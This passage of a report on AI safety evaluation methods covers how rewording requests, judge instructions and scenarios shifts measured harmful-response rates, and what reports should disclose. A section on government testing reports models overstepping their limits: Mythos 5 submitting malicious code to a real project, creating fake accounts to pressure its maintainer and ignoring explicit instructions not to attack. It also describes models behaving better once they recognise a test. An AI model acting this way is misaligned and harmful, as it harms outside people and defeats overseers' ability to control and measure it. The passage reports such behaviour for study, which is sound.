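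Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help on 55 of 370 requests (14.9%) with the canonical prompt, and on 103 (27.8%) in at least one of the five forms. So 48 requests that got a safe response on the canonical prompt got harmful help in another form. A tester who compared only the averages would miss this and conclude that rewording makes the model safer, because the canonical prompt had the highest rate of harmful help of the five forms. The averages were lower in the other forms because other requests moved the opposite way. In mixed English and Chinese, only 24 requests got harmful help, so at least 31 of the original 55 got a safe response.

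The rerun control produced no new unsafe responses from GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3, while the other four forms produced them on 34 and 23 requests respectively. Random variation between runs is therefore a poor explanation for those two models' new unsafe responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest rise but no rerun control. Some of its 48 new failures may be random variation, because it reasons before it answers, which gives its runs more chances to diverge, and Larsen found flips at temperature 0 in other models.

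The judge was fairly accurate on the 185 responses that one human annotator labelled without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement between the annotator and the judge on harmful content, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in mixed text.

A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the first on 95.2% of 250 responses, but this is less reassuring than it looks because most of those responses were plainly safe. One judge flagged 21 responses and the other 19, but they both flagged only 14. Because a request counts as a failure if it fails in at least one form, a false alarm on any form can add to the count. People could check for false alarms by reading the responses behind the 151 new failures across the five models.

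Changes in meaning explain little of the result. The judge rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the texts made by translation, but in only 82.4% of the indirect questions. When Zhou and colleagues left out the texts whose intent had changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's any-failure rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

A bigger limitation is that the same machine-translation tooling produced three of the four new forms. Its errors or odd phrasing can affect all three, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated perturbations would. But the indirect questions, which a language model wrote, added 4.6 points of new failures for Gemini 2.5 Pro on their own, so the effect isn't confined to translation.

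Zhou and colleagues also calculated that testing one form finds an average of 53% of the requests that fail in any of the five, and testing three finds 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of forms, because testing all five finds 100% by definition and adding a sixth could lower the other figures. The study didn't include typing errors, layout or personas.

### Why no form is always the dangerous one

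Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons, one between each new form and the canonical prompt for each model. Six differences were significant after correction for the number of tests, and in five of those the model gave harmful help less often. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where responses to 24 requests became unsafe and responses to 2 became safe. The tests could reliably detect only lopsided changes, such as a 78–22 split between the two directions, so they may have missed smaller effects.

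A likely explanation is that changing a request's form has two opposing effects. The new version may look less like the requests the model learned to refuse, which makes harmful help more likely. It may also be vaguer or harder to answer, which makes a useful response less likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses in Chinese fit this account. Its rate of harmful help fell from 14.9% on the canonical prompts to 7.8% in Chinese, but its refusal rate also fell, from 71.4% to 58.6%. At least a third of its Chinese responses were therefore neither refusals nor harmful help, compared with about a seventh of its responses to the canonical prompts. The 256-token limit may have cut off many of the Chinese responses before any harmful detail, especially if the model's reasoning counted towards the limit. With a higher limit, a tester might find that translation makes this model less safe.

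Xie and colleagues found similar reversals in 2024, when they rewrote the 440 instructions in SORRY-Bench in 20 linguistic styles and tested eight models. The table shows how some of these styles changed the share of instructions that four models fulfilled, in percentage points. A Caesar cipher shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet.

| Style | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
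|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rate (%) | 30 | 35 | 18 | 67 |
| Phrased as a question | +2 | −1 | −1 | −13 |
| Misspellings | +5 | +1 | +12 | +2 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +17 | +16 |
| Tamil | +1 | +34 | +56 | −49 |
| Caesar cipher | +16 | −33 | −18 | −67 |
| Logical appeal | +60 | +43 | +67 | +13 |

Most of the models couldn't decode the cipher and wrote nonsense, which the judge counted as a refusal. GPT-4o could probably decode it, and it fulfilled more requests. Mistral 7B struggled with Tamil. Gemma 7B understood it well enough to help, but apparently not well enough to refuse as it did in English. A model can therefore have a low rate of fulfilling harmful requests in an unusual form because it doesn't understand them, and the rate may rise when the developer releases a more capable model.

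Some styles did have a consistent effect. Technical terms raised fulfilment in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points, and five persuasion techniques raised it in 39 of 40 combinations of technique and model. Persuasive text is adversarial, because its purpose is to win compliance. The finding that no form is uniformly dangerous therefore applies to fairly neutral rewordings and should not be extended to attacks. The models are also old, and changes of 1 or 2 points could be sampling noise.

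### Harmless and ambiguous requests

Zhou and colleagues also put 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for catching excessive refusals, through the same process. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of these prompts got an answer in the canonical form but a refusal in at least one other. DeepSeek-V3 newly refused 18.0% of the harmless prompts and newly gave harmful help on 6.2% of the harmful ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 6.0% and 7.0%.

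Some requests may lie close to the point where a model switches between answering and refusing, so that almost any change of wording pushes some across in each direction. This would explain the refusals of harmless requests. It would also mean that rewording exposes general instability rather than specifically weakening the safeguards, and that making the model more cautious would probably increase these refusals. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result, because the harmless and harmful prompts covered different topics and the harmless ones had no rerun control.

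Rewording a request should be especially likely to change whether the response is safe when the request could serve a good or a bad purpose. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts and tested 20 models on them. Each set had a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. On average, all five wordings of the ambiguous prompt got a safe response in 53.24% of sets and an unsafe one in 21.39%. In the other 25.37%, some wordings got a safe response and others an unsafe one, so a tester who tried only one wording could have labelled the model either safe or unsafe on that request.

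Uppaal and colleagues report no rerun control, and they ran most of the models at their default temperatures. Suppose wording has no effect, but each response has a 5% chance of getting a different label from the usual one for that prompt. The share of mixed sets would be

1 − 0.95⁵ − 0.05⁵ ≈ 23%

That is close to the observed share, so we can't attribute the 25.37% to paraphrasing without a baseline. Five of the models ran at temperature 0, and comparing their mixed sets with those of the other 15 would be an easy first check. Rerunning the original ambiguous prompts five times would be a better check.

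The judge was also less accurate on ambiguous prompts. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points, compared with 0.56 for a typical individual annotator. Nearly all of the judge's error was in one direction, so the shares of safe and unsafe sets depend partly on this judge's threshold for harm.

In another test, Uppaal and colleagues took prompts that had led a model to give an unsafe response and asked the same model whether each one called for a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal for prompts it had already answered with unsafe detail. Asking a model how it should respond is therefore a poor way to find out what it will do when given the request.

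### Rewording the judge's instructions

A tester can also keep the responses fixed and perturb the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the responses under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions told the judge to assess each response either claim by claim or as a whole, and either gave it an expert role or didn't. Each of these four combinations had three wordings.

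DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 sets, although its responses never changed. GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from plain rewording, which moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points within a single combination.

The third wording in each combination was usually the strictest. Zhang points to phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" in the versions with a role. But the third wording was about as strict without a role, so the cause is probably something else in the text.

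Copyright requests, which made up 100 of the 400, account for most of the instability. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the 12 sets of instructions, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. The published category figures imply that the average harmful rate on the other 300 requests moved by at most about 3.5 points. Larsen's flips between runs were also concentrated in copyright. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as harmful copying, and a tester who cares about weapons or cybercrime should look at those categories separately.

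The rankings of the six models were fairly similar across the sets of instructions, with an average tau of 0.89. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every set. In the middle of the ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under all six claim-by-claim instructions, but the order varied when the judge assessed responses as a whole. Zhang's claim that the safest end is also stable is less convincing. MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate or tied for it every time, but when Zhang resampled the requests, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 depended on the instructions in 51.5% of the samples.

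Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions are most accurate. No independent readers checked whether the 12 sets were equivalent, either. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, but they studied judges of quality rather than safety. Annotators scored pairs of reworded instructions on whether they required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100.

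Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. Kappa was 0.89 when judges received the same instructions five times, but averaged 0.40 when the instructions were reworded. People given the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Run-to-run variation therefore explains little of the judges' disagreement, and people seem much less affected by the rewording.

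Averaging a model's scores over several wordings may help. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models that classify images, with or without text, as safe or unsafe. Across 15 rewordings, the probability of "unsafe" for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Averaging all 15 gave better probabilities than the best single wording in 13 of 14 cases. Averaging just three typically achieved 60% of the improvement that all 15 gave over a typical single wording.

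### How government testers vary scenarios

For agents, testers often change the situation as well as the wording. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to do this after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, so a tester who checked one random run would have had a 79% chance of missing the problem. UK AISI acknowledged that its design choices and configuration had partly enabled the behaviour.

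In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, with up to 16 edits stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Because these edits add reasons not to attack, a safe model should attack less as they accumulate. This makes the replay a directional test rather than an invariance test.

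Mythos 5's answers to questions changed as they should. After about four edits, most of them described attacking as harmful and out of scope. But the model continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits, so a consistency score would have rated its behaviour under those edits as perfect. When the testers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

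Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the testers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and actions remained only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model has a permitted target and has already failed to reach it. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

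| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 look safe in the new scenarios, but both frequently attacked in the replays. The starting point probably explains much of the difference, since a replay begins with an attack almost ready, whereas in a new scenario the model has to devise one. When GPT-5.5 stopped in the new scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so its 0% attack rate may not hold where attacking is easier.

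A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Mythos 5 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked less, so their lower rates may come from better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret. A variant that looks artificial could therefore make a model appear safer just by revealing the test.

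Other government tests vary the scenario more systematically. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) varies the motivation for a piece of research, the type of activity, whether the model faces replacement and how much autonomy it has. The tested models couldn't reliably distinguish these scenarios from real use. UK AISI describes a suite of 297 such scenarios, with people reviewing some of the automated grading. As with personas, testers need to decide in advance which behaviour would be wrong in every version. Even then, evaluations that predict real-world behaviour are difficult to build, as Anthropic notes in a separate assessment of its own incidents.

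### Which claims survived

Large differences between models tended to survive a change of perturbation. Claims about a single request, a fixed limit or the complete absence of a behaviour survived much less often.

| Claim | What changed | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o gives harmful help least often of five models | Form of the request | Yes, though its lead on paraphrases was a single request |
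| GPT-4o-mini is safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Form of the request | No, the order reversed in Chinese (13.5% against 7.8%) |
| A request that got a safe response once will do so again | Form of the request | No, 5% to 13% of requests became unsafe in another form |
| DeepSeek V3 is the least safe of six models | Judge's instructions | Yes, in all 12 sets |
| DeepSeek V3 gives harmful help on under 20% of requests | Judge's instructions | In only 3 of the 12 sets |
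| Mythos 5 attempts unsanctioned attacks | Scenario | Yes, in both the replays and the new scenarios |
| GPT-5.5 does not attempt such attacks | Scenario | No, it attacked in the replays |

None of these studies changed the form of the request and the judge's instructions together, so a claim that survived one change might still fail under both. A good first step would be to use Zhang's 12 sets of instructions to rejudge the responses that Zhou and colleagues collected, which would show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 14.9% to 27.8% holds under both a lenient and a strict judge.

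## What a report should state

A report on the tests by Zhou and colleagues could give Gemini 2.5 Pro's "rate of harmful help" as either 14.9% or 27.8%. To understand either figure, readers would need the report to list the forms of the requests and the rule for combining them. Existing guidance covers many of the settings behind such figures, but mostly leaves perturbations optional or doesn't mention them.

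### What existing guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three relevant, non-binding documents in 2026. The first, AI 800-3, is about statistics. NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. It recommends that evaluators state which one they are reporting and disclose their statistical assumptions. Reworded versions of a question could count as part of the wider population, but the summary doesn't mention perturbations.

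The second document, AI 800-2, is NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST invited comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft discusses sensitivity analyses and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item. The comment asks NIST to also recommend that reports include the effect of perturbations on performance.

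The third is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Its default template for models has optional fields for robustness results and for the stability of evaluation results, such as confidence intervals. The draft defines "optional" as carrying no particular expectation that anyone will fill in the field. A developer could therefore follow the template fully without disclosing any perturbations.

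The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed advice in *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that evaluators document the sampling settings, the number of runs, the rule for combining them, and every change they made to a prompt while tuning it. It also recommends tuning prompts on different questions from the ones they report. Readers could then see if a tester had tried 20 prompts and published only the best. But the Network doesn't ask for results on variants of the final prompt. Its advice also excludes red teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it wouldn't apply to most of the safety tests in the previous section.

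The Network also describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. Perturbing prompts would be a natural way to support a claim of external validity, but an evaluator could try to meet these three requirements in other ways, so they don't oblige evaluators to disclose perturbations.

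Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none reports how much of its variance comes from prompt wording or temperature. AILuminate, from MLCommons, is a test rather than a reporting standard. It originally used several judges, but since version 1.2 it has used one deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained. This evaluator gives the same response the same label every time, which removes judge noise but not any consistent bias.

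*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the published checklist most relevant to perturbation tests. Evaluators who follow it register their plan before running the test, then document and justify any departure from it. Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, give very little information about why they include some benchmarks and whether others went unreported. PREP-Eval is meant for any kind of AI evaluation, so evaluators would cover perturbations in their own plan.

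### A minimum list and seven additions

The clearest minimum for prompt sensitivity is by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies. They want every study to publish five things:

1. the exact prompt template
2. the decoding settings, such as temperature
3. the policy on item order
4. the number of prompt variants
5. the rule for aggregating results

These five items make a test much easier to repeat, but they give little idea of what it covers. "Twenty variants" could mean twenty paraphrases or twenty sets of typing errors, and a model may handle one much better than the other. A report on a perturbation test should add seven items.

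| Addition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Families | Which families the test used, why they fit the claim, and which ones the tester tried or considered and left out |
| Dose | How much the text changed, with the generator, its settings and its random seed |
| Meaning checks | The standard, who applied it, and how many variants failed |
| Run-to-run baseline | How often results changed when the same prompt ran again |
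| Results by family | A score and an interval for each family, before any averaging |
| Judge instructions | The full text, the judge's version and settings, and its agreement with people for each model tested |
| Per-item outputs | The mark for every question, variant and run |

A report should name the perturbation families the tester used, because the choice can change which model wins, as it did in Golsefid's tests. It should also give the tester's reasons for the choice, so readers can check that the families fit the claim. It should list the rejected families too, because this makes it harder to hide a bad result.

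A percentage isn't enough to specify a perturbation. Tran notes that researchers keep writing their own versions of the same perturbation, and that small differences between versions make their results hard to compare. In his tool, a rule-based perturbation always produces the same text from the same input, settings and seed, so a tester can publish all three and others can regenerate the variants. A model's paraphrases can't be reliably regenerated this way, so the tester has to publish or archive the paraphrases themselves. If a variant combines two perturbations, the report should also state their order. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld".

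Checking whether variants keep the original prompt's meaning can also reveal faults in the code that generates them. Tran's checks exposed two defects in his perturbation code, which he then fixed. A report should give the number of rejected variants so that readers can judge how many faulty ones may have gone undetected. It should also say whether variants had to keep the same meaning or only the same correct answer, since adding a persona can change a prompt's meaning without changing the correct answer.

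The Network advises evaluators to document how many times they ran each item. A report should also state how much the results differed between those runs. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how many of the ranking changes in Brittlebench came from the perturbations.

Results for each perturbation family show whether an overall ranking holds across families, which the average alone can't show. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that if reasonable changes to the test reverse a ranking, the report should describe the ranking as sensitive to the protocol instead of giving one official order.

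The report should state the judge's instructions as carefully as the prompt, because changing them can greatly alter a model's measured harmful rate, as Zhang found. If a program marks the answers instead, the report should give its matching rule and the number of unreadable answers under each perturbation.

A report should include per-item outputs so that other people can correct a mistake, such as the possible miscount of shuffled options by Kamal and colleagues, without rerunning the models. These outputs also show, as researchers at Princeton University point out, whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different tasks on each run. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in this way, and a company can plan around failures only if they are consistent. If the questions or responses are too dangerous to publish, the tester can still release the marks under anonymous item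 numbers.

A report on an attack should also state the details that Ulurmak and Kurban list: how it defines harmful behaviour, what access the attacker has, how many tries the attacker gets and when to stop, how it treats partial compliance, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that readers can't compare success rates without knowing the number of tries.

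### A model report

In this invented example, a company is choosing between models A and B to answer billing questions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model answers our customers' billing questions more accurately when they mistype or use their own words? |
| Models and settings | Exact versions and dates of the runs in file 1; default sampling settings |
| Template and item order | Our live template, in file 2; a new conversation for every question, so earlier questions have no effect |
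| Families | Typing errors and rewording, because both are common in our customers' messages. We fixed this choice before running either model. We left out adversarial text, which needs a security test, and user descriptions, which need a fairness test |
| Variants and dose | One variant per family for each question. Two typing errors per 100 characters, the rate in 500 real messages; generator and seed in file 3. Support staff wrote the rewordings, in file 4 |
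| Meaning checks | Two readers checked that every variant had the same correct answer. We dropped 41 of 1,041 questions and kept 1,000 |
| Runs | Two per question in each condition |
| Judge | Version, settings and instructions in file 5; it agreed with people on 96% of 300 responses from A and 95% of 300 from B |
| Aggregation | Average over runs, then over questions; no average across families |
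| Per-item outputs | All 12,000 marks, in file 6 |

The next table gives the results. The last two columns show how many marks changed beyond the run-to-run baseline, which is the share of marks that changed between identical runs of the canonical prompt (4% for A and 5% for B).

| Condition | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's lead in points (95% interval) | Excess changes, A | Excess changes, B |
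|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical prompt | 86% | 84% | 2 (−0.2 to 4.2) | – | – |
| Typing errors | 77% | 81% | −4 (−6.2 to −1.8) | 12% | 5% |
| Rewording | 82% | 77% | 5 (2.8 to 7.2) | 8% | 10% |

The company should conclude that A is better on reworded questions and B is better on misspelled ones. To choose one model, it needs to estimate how common each kind of message is. If a share w of messages resembles the misspelled set and the rest resembles the reworded set, A's lead is

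−4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 9w

This is positive when w is below about 0.56. Many real messages will have both problems, so the company should also test some variants that combine them.

Here are three bad reports of the same results:

- "Model A is more accurate than Model B and keeps 95% of its accuracy under realistic perturbations."
- "Model B is more robust than Model A, keeping 96% of its accuracy on real-world text compared with 90%."
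- "The two models are equally robust, with average scores of 79.5% and 79% under perturbation."

The percentages in all three sentences are correct. The first comes from rewording (82/86) and the second from typing errors (81/84 and 77/86), but the perturbation family is missing from both. The first also presents a 2-point lead as real although its interval includes zero. In the third, two clear differences in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. A reader who saw only one of these sentences couldn't tell that the others were possible.

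### Cost and pilot studies

A single run on the canonical prompts would have needed 1,000 responses from each model. The full test needed 6,000, and each extra family would add 2,000. This is a serious objection to asking small teams to test more families.

Messing recommends starting with a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in practice, then using his planning formula to decide where to spend the rest of the budget. In one of his checks, a small sample led to broadly the same advice as a full run eight times larger. The gain in precision can be modest, as on AILuminate, where using fewer items and more judges for the same money reduced the standard error by 9%.

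They were larger on MMLU, where he had only 200 questions. A plan that used one wording stopped improving when the questions ran out. A plan based on a 30-question pilot then moved on to new wordings, and at the larger budgets its error fell to about half that of the single-wording plan.

A pilot is much less useful for deciding that a family of perturbations is harmless. If a pilot has 100 questions and a perturbation changes the mark on 10% of them, the standard error of the drop in the model's score is about √(0.10/100), or 3.2 points, so the pilot could easily miss a real 3-point drop. The tester should keep every family that the claim covers in the main test and use the pilot to set the number of questions, wordings, judges and runs. If the budget is too small for that test, the tester should narrow the claim.

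### Choosing the flattering result

Testers who are asked to choose families that fit their claim can also choose families that favour their preferred model. Suppose two models are equally good, a tester tries six families, and the measured difference between the models in each family has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the results are independent, the preferred model will lead by about 1.4 points on average in the family where it does best. There is also a 14% chance that it will have a statistically significant lead in at least one family.

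The same thing can happen with prompts and judges. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues' study of text labelling, in which someone could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt to suit their purpose.

He also estimated how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting many variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 there before its launch. Messing assumed that the variants differ only by noise, so that

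expected gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where K is the number of variants, the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. For K = 27, the expected maximum is about 2, so the best variant scores about two standard deviations too high.

The table shows the gain in Elo rating points, which are based on wins and losses. The first column of results uses the 4,676 comparisons in Messing's data. The second shows his projection for models with 3,464 votes each, the median at launch on the live leaderboard.

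| How the comparisons are scored | Gain in the data | Projected gain with more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one wording of its instructions | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three judges and five wordings | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over judges and wordings therefore cut the range for gaming by about 43%, from 56 points to 32. Under the usual Elo formula, a 56-point lead would make a model appear to win 58% of the time against an equal opponent, and a 32-point lead 55%. Averaging over only the judges or only the wordings left a range of 46 points, so most of the reduction required averaging over both.

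The 43% cut comes from a fairly small set of votes. With more votes the projected cut is about 83%, because extra votes reduce the noise from voters but not the noise from using a single judge and wording. The wordings are versions of the judge's instructions, so the estimate doesn't measure how much a developer could gain by choosing a convenient perturbation family. It also leaves out other ways to game a leaderboard, such as withdrawing bad scores or training on the leaderboard's data.

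Averaging doesn't help if the tester chooses what to average after seeing the results. The tester should therefore fix the families, doses and aggregation rule in advance, as Carro and colleagues propose for evaluations in general. The Network describes registering experiments, and even draft reports, before work on a model begins. A developer could still run the test privately, pick the families that gave the best results and then register them as the plan. A plan is more convincing if an outside evaluator registers it before getting access to the model. A developer who tests its own model should disclose any earlier runs.

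### Training on published perturbations

If a tester publishes every variant, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Some of that training may make a model more robust, for example if it learns from published misspellings to handle new ones. The score is misleading only if the improvement is limited to the published variants.

A tester can publish the types and strengths of perturbation with a sample of variants, and keep back another set made in the same way. If a model scores much better on the published variants than on the hidden ones, it has probably learned the published texts. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a similar comparison by Scale AI, which wrote new maths problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some Phi and Mistral models scored considerably lower on the new problems, while some leading models scored about the same on both sets.

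NIST already uses hidden data on a larger scale. Its AITE programme tests models on datasets that developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Ulurmak and Kurban note that hidden variants make the test harder for outsiders to check. They suggest keeping some items fixed so that scores stay comparable over time, and regularly replacing the hidden ones. A tester could publish each hidden set and its per-item marks after replacing it, so that others can check the meaning of the variants and look for marking errors.

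### Wide ranges and real differences

Reporting only a range over perturbations can make different models look the same. In the invented report, A's scores run from 77% to 86% and B's from 77% to 84%. A reader who saw only those ranges might conclude that the test couldn't distinguish the models, although their scores differed clearly in each family.

The ranges overlap because typing errors and rewording lower both models' scores. The table of leads avoids this problem by comparing A and B on the same questions under the same perturbation. A report should use the leads to compare models, but it can still give the range for readers who have already chosen a model and want to know how badly it might do.

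A lead that looks clear on the canonical questions sometimes disappears because the interval around it is wide. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both results can be right because they are about different sets of questions. The same applies to wording, so a narrow interval from one template supports only a claim about that template.
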